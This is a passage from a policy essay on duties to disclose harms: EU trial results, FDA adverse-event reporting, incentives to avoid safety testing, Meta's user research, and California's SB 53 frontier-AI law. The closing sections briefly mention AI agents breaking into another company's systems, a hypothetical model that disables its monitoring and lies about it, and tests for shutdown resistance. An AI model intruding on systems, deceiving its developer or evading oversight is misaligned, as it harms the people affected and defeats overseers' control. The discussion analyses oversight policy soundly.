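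The study covers a small part of a registry that holds more than 8,400 trials, most of them unfinished or only recently completed. Sponsors may improve as they get used to the system. But the old registry also required results within a year, so the duty was familiar.

EMA promised better guidance and more reminders when the study appeared. On June 15, twenty health and transparency groups wrote to its management board asking for more, and they received a reply within three weeks. In EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the regulators said that CTIS now emailed sponsors directly about their obligations and that each country's overdue trials could be monitored. They also promised to publish the number of trials with available results by the end of 2026. Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, said the group had never seen a regulator respond so quickly to a campaign.

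In its reply, EMA did not promise that anyone would check what the documents contained. It said it shares responsibility for quality with the European Commission and the member states, which makes it easy for each to leave the work to the others. EMA runs the registry, but national regulators have the power to punish sponsors, and Bruckner asked when the first of them would impose a fine.

The campaigners have since written to all 30 national regulators about their plans. Formindep (2026), a French group that supports the campaign, published a letter with an appendix listing trials that had broken the rules. Regulators can now look up such trials in CTIS, but EMA has not agreed to let the public do the same. A single total for Europe would not show which sponsors had failed to report or which countries had let them.

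## Reporting harm from drugs and devices

Even a trial whose sponsor posts the results on time can miss a rare reaction. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000, there is about an 86 per cent chance that a trial giving it to 3,000 people will have no cases, since (1 − 1/20,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86. Cases start to appear once hundreds of thousands of people take the drug, but each doctor may see only one. Adverse-event reporting brings those cases together. It is the oldest event-triggered duty in this area, and Bommasani and colleagues include a version of it among their principles for governing AI.

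### Who must report, and how quickly

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a drug on sale | A serious and unexpected adverse event | FDA | 15 days |
| Maker of a drug on sale | Most other adverse events | FDA | Every quarter for three years, then every year |
| Company running a drug trial | A serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | FDA and the trial's doctors | 15 days, but 7 days to the FDA for a death or a threat to life |
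| Device maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| Hospital or nursing home | A death or serious injury that a device may have caused | Deaths to the FDA and the maker, injuries to the maker | 10 working days |
| Doctor or patient | Any harm they choose to report | FDA or the maker | None |

The rule for drugs on sale, reprinted in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event in a person who used the drug, "whether or not considered drug related". A company therefore can't withhold a report because it blames the patient's age or another medicine. Section 8(e) gives chemical companies more room to judge the cause.

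An adverse event is serious if it involves death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if the patient needs treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific version of it.

Suppose a company sells a blood pressure pill whose label mentions raised liver enzymes. On March 3 a pharmacist in Lyon tells the company that a patient's liver has failed. The company must report the case to the FDA by March 18, because liver failure is much worse than what the label describes and the rule covers foreign cases. It must also investigate and send anything new within 15 days of learning it. The report includes the dose, the dates, the patient's other medicines, whether the patient improved after stopping the pill, and whether the reaction came back on restarting it. If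 the patient improved and the reaction then came back, that is about the strongest evidence a single case can offer that the pill caused it.

If the label had already listed liver failure, the company would not have to send the French case, and a similar American case could wait for the next periodic report. This spares the FDA urgent reports about known side effects. But a known side effect can become more common, for example because of a bad batch, and the FDA might not hear about it for months. Companies had to report such increases urgently until the FDA revoked that requirement in June 1997.

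Under the rule, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. This provision is meant to make companies less afraid to report. If a company fails to report, the FDA may withdraw its approval of the drug. That would be drastic for a useful medicine, because patients would lose access to it too.

Device makers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody, if the same fault could kill or seriously injure someone next time. This brings the device rules part of the way towards a finding-triggered duty. Importers have their own duties, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

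### Selacryn, Oraflex and the growth of the rules

Drug makers had been under the reporting duty for 17 years when SmithKline began selling Selacryn, a blood pressure drug, in 1979. The company withdrew the drug in January 1980 because it damaged patients' livers. Investigators linked it to 36 deaths. In December 1984 the company pleaded guilty to 34 misdemeanours for failing to report liver damage to the FDA on time and for misleading labels.

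Eli Lilly launched Oraflex, an arthritis drug, in the United States in May 1982 and withdrew it that August, after Britain suspended sales. Lilly had not told the FDA about four deaths and six illnesses among patients abroad. In August 1985, the company pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanours and paid a $25,000 fine. Its former chief medical officer paid $15,000.

Prosecutors had an easier task in these cases than EPA had against DuPont. They could compare the date a company learned of a death with the date it told the FDA, without having to prove that a laboratory result amounted to a "substantial risk". But the fines, at $1,000 a count, were negligible for companies of that size. The criminal record and the sight of a senior doctor in court probably did more to deter them.

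The FDA revised its drug rule in February 1985, between the two guilty pleas. The current text explicitly covers serious and unexpected events "whether foreign or domestic".

In 1984 the FDA first required manufacturers and importers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The rule depended on hospitals telling manufacturers about problems. In 1986 the GAO, which audits for Congress, found that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which required hospitals and nursing homes to report as well.

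Later laws extended the system. FDA's *Postmarketing Safety Reports for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2014), which made drug companies file electronically, describes a December 2006 law on serious adverse events from nonprescription drugs. The 2007 act that required sponsors to post trial results also let the FDA respond to reports of harm by ordering a label change or a new safety study. Until then, the agency had mostly negotiated with companies over warnings. Congress also told it to search health records for harm instead of waiting for reports, and to publish a regular list of possible problems, which appears online as FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

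### From single reports to a safety signal

Most reports prove little on their own, because the patient's illness may have caused the reported symptoms. Analysts therefore look for reactions that are reported more often with one drug than with others. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction by the same share for other drugs.

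Suppose the FDA has 1,000 reports about one drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. It has 99,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 200 mention liver failure. The ratio is:

(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 99,000) = 2% ÷ 0.202% ≈ 9.9

Liver failure is therefore about ten times as common in this drug's reports as in the others. If it were equally common in reports about every drug, about two of the 1,000 would mention it. Under one common rule of thumb, a possible link between a drug and a reaction deserves attention if at least three reports mention both, the reaction is at least twice as common in the drug's reports as in the others, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from chance, is at least 4. Here that statistic is about 146.

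The result is a safety signal, meaning someone should now read the 20 cases. Several may describe the same patient, because a doctor, a hospital and a lawyer each sent a report. Other patients may have had hepatitis before they took the drug. If the remaining cases still suggest a problem, the agency can look for a comparison group in health records or ask the company for a study.

The ratio is unstable when there are few reports. A new drug with ten reports, one of which mentions liver failure, would have a ratio of almost 50 because of a single patient. Bayesian methods pull the ratio towards 1 until more reports arrive. They produce fewer false alarms, but may take longer to detect a real danger.

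The choice of method can become political. In September 2026 an investigation in The BMJ claimed that the method used to find safety signals in COVID vaccine reports was faulty and that the FDA had ignored the problem. Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, accused the journal of amplifying an old argument against vaccines. If one method flags a reaction and another does not, that is a good reason to examine the cases, but it does not show that the vaccine caused them.

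### Why the ratio is not a rate of harm

The calculation doesn't use the number of people who took the drug, so the ratio is 9.9 whether the 20 known cases occurred among 10 million people or 10,000. Among 10 million, they come to one in 500,000. Among 10,000, they come to one in 500, and doctors would probably stop prescribing the drug.

The ratio also depends on what else people report. Suppose a television programme about the same drug prompts 4,000 extra reports of headaches. The same 20 cases of liver failure now make up 0.4 per cent of the drug's 5,000 reports, and the ratio falls to 1.98, just below the usual threshold.

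Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?* The rise could mean that medicines became more dangerous or that people became more willing to report reactions. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using device reports to calculate rates, track them over time or compare devices.

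To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know how many people were exposed. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents* compared two sets of records on a group of drugs that make heart scans clearer. One came from the FDA's drug database, which received reports of nearly 22 million adverse events across all drugs between 2014 and 2024, including 1.8 million deaths, though many of those patients will have died of the illness they were being treated for. The other came from a Georgia hospital network whose staff log every adverse event. The network also knew how many doses it had given, so the researchers could calculate harm per 10,000 doses.

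### Reactions that nobody reports

The usual estimate of under-reporting comes from a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir. According to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the review covered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked for drug reactions themselves and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. The studies gave 43 estimates of the share of reactions that went unreported. The median was 94 per cent, and the middle half ran from 82 to 98 per cent. In studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85 per cent.

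Reporting rates vary too much to assume that 20 reports of liver failure stand for more than 300 cases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which sheets of skin die and peel away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and 4 per cent reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Estimating the true number of cases would mean multiplying the Canadian reports by 25 and the Australian ones by 1.4.

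Some of this loss is built into the system, because a doctor has to suspect the medicine before reporting it, and doctors rarely suspect a medicine when the harm is common anyway. Extra heart attacks among older patients are therefore harder to detect through reports than an unusual skin disease, although they may kill many more people. Requiring manufacturers to report does not help, because they can pass on only what reaches them. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review, observes that many signals still begin with a clinician who decides that an event may be worth reporting.

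Drug makers have also disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of this and discusses dexfenfluramine, a slimming drug that could cause dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs. A regulator who only counted reports would conclude that such companies had complied fully.

### Device reports that arrive late

Device makers file the vast majority of device reports, so regulators can check whether they report on time. Alexander Everhart and colleagues did this in a study published in The BMJ in March 2025. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, they took 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022 and, for each one, compared the date the company said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA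 received the report.

| When the report arrived | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's announcement opened with "over 1.2 million" reports that missed the deadline, and HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* put the share at about 3 in 10. Both figures count every report without a usable date as late. About 600,000 reports are known to be late, or 16 per cent of those with valid dates. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) described the result more accurately. The missing dates are a serious problem in themselves, because nobody can check whether a company obeyed the law if it left the field blank. Everhart's team wanted the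 FDA to make the date compulsory on electronic forms, which would be cheap.

The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 per cent of those about the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9 per cent of those about the least risky class. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so most companies can evidently meet the deadline.

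BD, which makes infusion pumps, was among the companies with the most late reports. A spokesman told MedTech Dive that the late reports resulted from an FDA inspection in March 2020, after which the company reviewed 2 million service records and reported what it found. If so, many of BD's late reports came from a belated effort to obey the law, and a company that never searched its records would look better in the data. The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported, or show whether the delays had hurt anyone.

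Philips's 2021 recall of breathing machines suggests that delays in reporting harm can matter. The company recalled more than 15 million machines because the foam inside them was breaking down. According to an investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, Philips had built up a backlog of thousands of reports of harm by the time it told the FDA.

### Too many urgent reports from cancer trials

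Companies running drug trials, by contrast, have tended to report too much. The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 urgent safety reports a year from 2006 to 2014. When FDA staff examined a random sample of 160, they judged only 22 (14 per cent) informative.

Patients with advanced cancer often go into hospital or die because of the cancer, so a report of one such death is almost no evidence about the drug. But a company loses only some staff time by sending a useless report, and risks prosecution and lawsuits if it withholds a useful one. Rules also differ between countries, so a company may find it simplest to send every report in every country. The FDA's reviewers and the doctors in the trial all have to go through these reports, and may stop reading them closely.

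The FDA had tried to reduce this noise in a rule of September 2010. A company running a trial now has to send an urgent report only if there is evidence that the drug caused the event. One case is enough for an event that is typically caused by drugs and otherwise rare, such as severe liver injury. One or a few cases may be enough for an event that drugs seldom cause but that is unusual in the trial's patients, such as a ruptured tendon. For events that the patients would often suffer anyway, the company must compare the trial groups and report if the event is more common among those taking the drug.

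Suppose a trial gives a drug to 500 people and a placebo to another 500, and 15 people in each group have heart attacks. Under the old practice, the company might have sent 15 or even 30 alarming letters about a drug that had shown no sign of harming the heart, but under the 2010 rule it should send none. If 24 people on the drug and 6 on the placebo had heart attacks, the company should send one report comparing the groups, which would be more useful than 24 letters about individual patients.

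This is statistically sound, but it lets the company judge whether the drug caused the harm, which the rule for marketed drugs does not. It also requires someone to look at which patients received the drug while the trial is still running, information that companies usually keep hidden to avoid bias. The FDA staff's review of the 160 reports, published in 2016, more than five years after the rule, found that uninformative reports were still a significant problem. Companies evidently still thought it safer to report too much than too little.

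### The device reports that doctors could not see

Device makers had flooded the FDA with paperwork much earlier. By the late 1990s, about 15 reviewers were receiving thousands of injury and malfunction reports each month. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, found reading so many near-identical reports "mind-numbing". Under his solution, which began in 2000, makers of some devices with well-known problems could send a spreadsheet every few months instead. Reviewers could then look for new faults and sudden increases.

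KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed in 2019 that the spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, the public database of device reports. Companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016, and the programme had covered about 100 types of device over the years. Kessler said the list of exempted devices had been public at the start, but the FDA later refused to provide a complete one. Robert Califf, who ran the agency in 2016, had never heard of the programme.

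Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, show how misleading MAUDE became. In 2016 it received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden system. The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski had looked for such reports after a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, and found none. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. A former device company manager said sales staff could print a device's short public record and show it to doctors.

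The FDA had created other exemptions. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports organs in the pelvis, could combine injuries alleged in lawsuits into a single report. One such report covered 1,175 patients but looked like one injury to anyone counting entries. Under an exemption for data from patient registries, the heart valve maker Edwards Lifesciences reported more than 1,800 deaths in summaries. Edwards argued that this prevented duplicates, since several people may report the same death. That concern is fair, but the FDA could have addressed it by publishing the spreadsheets.

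The FDA defended the programme as an efficient way to review familiar problems, and the spreadsheets may well have helped its own staff. It closed the programme in 2019 and that June released 5.7 million hidden reports, which Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events* dates from 1999 to 2019. The agency also reviewed the safety of staplers and tightened its oversight of them in October 2021. As with EPA's unpublished chemical notices, the companies using the exemptions had followed the rules, and the public learned of the problem from a reporter.

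*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study from November 2026 which found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. In 57 per cent of the summary reports, the company described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 11 per cent, the company wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the totals. That is few compared with the millions of device reports the FDA receives, but the omissions could badly distort the record of an individual device.

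### Products that reports helped to remove

The system worked quickly for RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. The FDA approved it in August 1998. In the trials, a few more vaccinated than unvaccinated babies had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated babies.

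Babies sometimes develop this blockage without any vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. The 15 reported cases were therefore not clearly more than expected. But CDC knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of the 15 babies had fallen ill within a week of being vaccinated. It asked doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. Further studies confirmed the link, at roughly one extra case for every 10,000 babies vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October.

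The reports alone could not have settled the matter. They worked because an agency with its own scientists was watching for this reaction, could quickly run a proper comparison, and was willing to act before the answer was certain.

Action on pelvic mesh took much longer. In 2011, after thousands of reports, the FDA warned that serious complications from mesh used to treat prolapsed organs were "not rare". According to KFF Health News, the agency then put the product in a stricter class and ordered safety studies, and most makers stopped selling it. Reports started this process, but the cost of the new studies and the many lawsuits also gave companies reasons to leave the market.

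### One database for every product

In August 2025 the FDA began publishing drug reports daily instead of quarterly. On March 11, 2026, it launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year. Those databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the agency expects to save $120 million over five years. Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, had long complained about the old system. In 2013, as a Johns Hopkins professor, he called the reporting of injuries from surgical robots "haphazard".

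Much of AEMS is the old drug database under a new name, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy for device makers. Combining the databases should still help outsiders, because a search of MAUDE returns at most 500 records and covers only the past ten years. The FDA also plans to use AEMS for consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions, which could let FDA staff compare what a company reports with what its employees say.

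Publishing reports faster will not fill in missing dates or make busy doctors more likely to file them. It may also lead more people to mistake the number of reports for the rate of harm. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to monitor how their products appear in AEMS and prepare for more questions from outsiders.

The FDA promised to add device reports by the end of May 2026. Morgan Lewis still described them that month as coming "in the near future", and the agency still described monthly updates on its MAUDE page.

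## Why a duty to report can discourage testing

The duties described so far mostly cover information that a company already has or receives from others. Section 8(e), for example, does not require a chemical company to look for dangers. A company that fears a bad result can skip the study, and a stricter reporting law gives it more reason to do so.

### A test that stops being worthwhile

Suppose a company is considering a safety test that costs $1 million and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a hazard. A clean result would bring in $2 million of extra sales. Finding a hazard would cost the company $20 million if the finding became public.

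If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. In millions of dollars, the test is worth:

0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0.4

If the company must disclose either result, the test is worth:

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 = −5.6

The company gains $400,000 on average by testing under the voluntary rule but loses $5.6 million under the mandatory one, so it would not test if disclosure were mandatory. The public would then hear neither good news nor bad, and the company would lose its chance to find and fix the hazard.

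This assumes that the company obeys the law. If it were willing to hide a bad result, and faced no fine on top of the $20 million, testing would still pay as long as the chance of exposure was below about 7 per cent. A duty enforced too weakly to make companies disclose may therefore do little to discourage testing. Better enforcement makes companies more likely to report what they find, but can also make them less willing to test.

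### What buyers assume about an untested product

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this trade-off with a mathematical model. In the model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does, and buyers who hear nothing must guess. Firms always have less reason to test when they must disclose the results, but either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything the firms know. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and those with good results publish them, so some people buy a useful product they would otherwise have avoided. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple way to tell which effect would be larger.

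Their conclusion is milder than the −5.6 above, because in their model a test is always worth something before subtracting its cost, even to a firm that must publish the result. One of their examples helps explain why. In it, nine customers value a product at $5 and a tenth values it at $7. The product costs nothing to make, and will do each buyer either $4 of harm (80 per cent likely) or $6 of harm (20 per cent likely).

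| What buyers know | Best price | Buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average harm, $4.40 | $0.60 | 10 | $6 |
| The harm is $4 | $1 | 10 | $10 |
| The harm is $6 | $1 | 1 | $1 |

A firm will earn 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $1 = $8.20 on average if it tests and discloses, compared with $6 if it doesn't test. It should therefore test if testing costs less than $2.20.

Testing is profitable in the model because buyers already allow for the danger in an untested product. A bad result can cost a company much more than a good one earns if buyers had assumed the product was safe, or if regulators and courts act only when someone produces evidence. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, by the law professor Wagner (1997), argues that this is usually true of chemicals. Consumers appear to assume that most products are safe whether or not anyone has studied them, and a manufacturer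 that reports a worrying result may face demands for more tests or limits on sales. If Wagner is right, the starker example is closer to reality than the model.

### Whether silence looks suspicious

One reply is that buyers will treat a firm's silence as a bad sign. An older theory holds that this should force every firm to disclose its results. The safest of the silent firms would publish to distinguish itself from the others, then the next safest would do the same, until only the most dangerous had a reason to stay silent.

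That theory works only if every firm knows how safe its product is. When some firms have not tested, a firm with a bad result can pass for one of them, or as Polinsky and Shavell put it, "ride on the coattails" of the ignorant firms. A reporting duty may even make silence look more innocent, because buyers who trust firms to obey the law will conclude that a silent firm hasn't tested. In the first example, testing would become worthwhile only if buyers' reaction to silence cost the firm more than $5.6 million.

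### How lawsuits change the sums

Liability can give a company a reason to test. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Suppose the $20 million is compensation the company will owe if the product is hazardous, whether or not it ran a test. Without the test, it expects to lose 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. With the test, it expects to lose $5.6 million, so testing is worth $400,000 even if disclosure is mandatory. This assumes that good news still brings in $2 million. Buyers who expect full compensation have less reason to care about the result, so the money would perhaps come from cheaper insurance instead.

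Under negligence, a company pays damages only if it took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms in their model would take the required care and so escape liability, which restores their incentive to avoid testing.

Wagner's objection is more practical. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must show that the chemical more likely than not caused it, which usually takes research that the manufacturer is best placed to do. A manufacturer that has done no research will generally escape liability, whereas testing may produce evidence against it. Wagner criticises an earlier article by Shavell for assuming that victims could get this evidence elsewhere. The objection is weaker when the injury is immediate, or when the disease is so rare that doctors can trace it to one product. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes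 liability rules that would make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know.

### Compulsory tests for drugs, optional tests for chemicals

A separate duty to test takes the choice away. A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States without trials, so avoiding them means giving up the product. Chemical companies have had much more freedom. Wagner reproduces estimates that the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, published in 1984:

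| Available safety data | Drugs and their inactive ingredients | Unregulated chemicals in commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for a complete health assessment | 18% | None |
| Enough for a partial assessment only | 18% | 10 to 12% |
| No toxicity data | 25% | 76 to 82% |

Wagner also writes that at least a partial assessment was possible for 92 per cent of drugs, but that appears to be the share among drugs that already had a minimum of toxicity data. The table gives 36 per cent for all drugs and their ingredients, still more than three times the figure for most chemicals.

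TSCA let EPA order tests only after it found that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts would reach people or the environment. If a company had no data, EPA had little basis for finding a risk. By 1989, EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals. Makers of new chemicals had to submit any studies they had but did not have to run a standard set of tests. Only about 17 per cent of their notices contained any information on long-term safety.

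In 2016 Congress amended TSCA through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. EPA can now demand tests by issuing an order instead of writing a regulation, which takes much longer. When it needs data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, it no longer has to show first that the chemical may be dangerous. EPA must also decide what risk each new chemical poses before production starts. Previously, a company could go ahead if the agency did nothing within the review period. But Congress did not require a basic set of safety tests for every chemical, so testing still depends largely on whether EPA asks for it.

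### Do companies really avoid studies?

The shortage of chemical data fits the theory, but it also has simpler explanations. By 1996, testing whether a single chemical caused cancer cost $2 million to $4 million, and rivals selling the same chemical could use the results for free. Wagner also cites a study of nine companies, which found that managers could mistakenly assume someone else in the firm had checked a product's safety.

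Cost alone doesn't explain why companies leave chemicals untested. A company that sells a chemical in huge quantities can spread the cost of a test over more sales, yet the National Research Council found that chemicals produced in volumes above a million pounds a year were no better tested than the rest. We would expect this if companies saw little benefit in knowing the results.

The reporting duty itself is harder to blame. Section 8(e) took effect only seven years before the council's study, and many of the chemicals had presumably gone untested for much longer. Wagner concludes only that disclosure requirements do not encourage research on a large share of chemicals. Large companies kept testing after 1977, or they would not have had thousands of results to report, but nobody can count the studies they might have run without the duty. Thirteen years after the council's study, the Environmental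 Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) still found that basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals sold in the United States.

### Meta's research on its users

Recent allegations against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offer more direct evidence from inside a company. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes documents that American school districts cited in a lawsuit against Meta and other social media companies. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using its platforms. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and did not publish the result, although staff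 privately told its head of public policy that the findings were valid. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped because the method was flawed. According to Legal Reader, he said Mercury was a pilot meant to get around "expectation effects" and had failed. People who expect to feel better after leaving Facebook may report that they do, whatever the platform's real effect.

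This objection is serious because participants in such a study know whether they have stopped. The researcher quoted in the filing also vouched only for an effect on social comparison, not on depression. But a flawed pilot is usually a reason to design a better study, and the school districts say Meta stopped studying the question. However, a much larger experiment released in 2025, which paid some Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts, had 27 authors, including eight Meta researchers. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the experiment found little evidence of harm. Meta evidently did not block all such research, though it would have had difficulty suppressing a study with many university authors.

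Even if the school districts are right, Mercury does not show that a reporting duty discouraged research, because the districts' complaint is that Meta chose to keep the results to itself. Allegations about Meta's virtual reality products come closer to showing this. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies, and Congress began asking questions. Six current and former researchers allege that Meta then used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research, according to *Former Meta researchers* (2025). A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn cites guidance against asking teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. If these accounts are accurate, the leak made bad findings riskier for Meta, and Meta responded by learning less, much as the model predicts.

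Meta disputes these claims. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), one former researcher quotes the company's defence that its lawyers had long advised research teams and that the changes after Haugen's leak were meant to make research accurate. The researcher replies that lawyers stopped some work and edited other work to obscure its findings. A Meta spokesperson called the disclosure "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Another of the researchers rejects that description in answers to the same committee, citing sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst defended keeping user research private, arguing that the leak had shown how easily outsiders could misrepresent it.

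The states' case produced no verdict. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. The deal left the school districts' claims open, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and internal documents to check that the company complies, but the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Matthew Lawrence, a law professor who had read the settlement only briefly, said it contained "no real disclosure of harm".

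### Which AI tests a developer could drop

AI developers have less freedom than chemical companies had in 1977, but they still choose most of their own tests. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Neither law lists the experiments a developer must run. Under SB 53, a developer that had promised a certain test could remove it from the framework, though it would have to publish and justify the change if it was material.

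A law that made a developer report every bad result would give it a stronger reason to skip tests or run them less thoroughly. Work that the developer never promised to do, such as an open-ended search for signs that a model deceives its operators, would be easier to drop than work it had promised. The developer could also put less effort into a required test, for example by giving the model fewer attempts at a dangerous task.

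Developers will probably keep running tests they need for commercial reasons, even if they must report the hazards they find. A developer that sells a coding model has to measure how well it writes software, and those tests can reveal an ability to carry out cyberattacks. Customers also want to know whether an agent will follow instructions. An experiment on whether a model would resist being shut down has less obvious commercial value, so a reporting duty is more likely to discourage it.

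Lawmakers could require particular tests, but they would have to know which ones are needed. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes with a rider weighing 150 pounds but need not test them with a heavier rider or check how long the cables last. Bicycles change little from year to year, but a list of tests for AI models would need frequent revision. A developer could also run every test on the list without investigating a danger that its own staff had only begun to suspect.

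## AI reporting laws and the incident they did not cover

No American state requires an AI developer to report every dangerous test result. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but their reporting duties mostly apply to incidents that have already happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

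### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener.

The law's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reprints, set two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of certain risks.

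Training on this scale is so expensive that California's law can cover only a few companies. The law will therefore probably avoid one weakness of section 8(e), the chemical reporting duty, which applies to thousands of firms that may never have heard of it.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

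- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

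A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

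The first three kinds of incident are event-triggered, because someone must already have been harmed. If spies copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report. The law's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition that also includes theft of weights if it causes property damage, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*.

Only the rule on deception is triggered by a finding, so it could require a developer to report misalignment before anyone is harmed. However, its exception for evaluations excludes many of the most likely cases. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes in its guide to the rules that deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Suppose a model switches off its own monitoring and lies about it. The developer may have to report this if it happens while the model is writing ordinary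 code for the company's staff, but not if it happens in a test built to tempt the model to switch off its monitoring.

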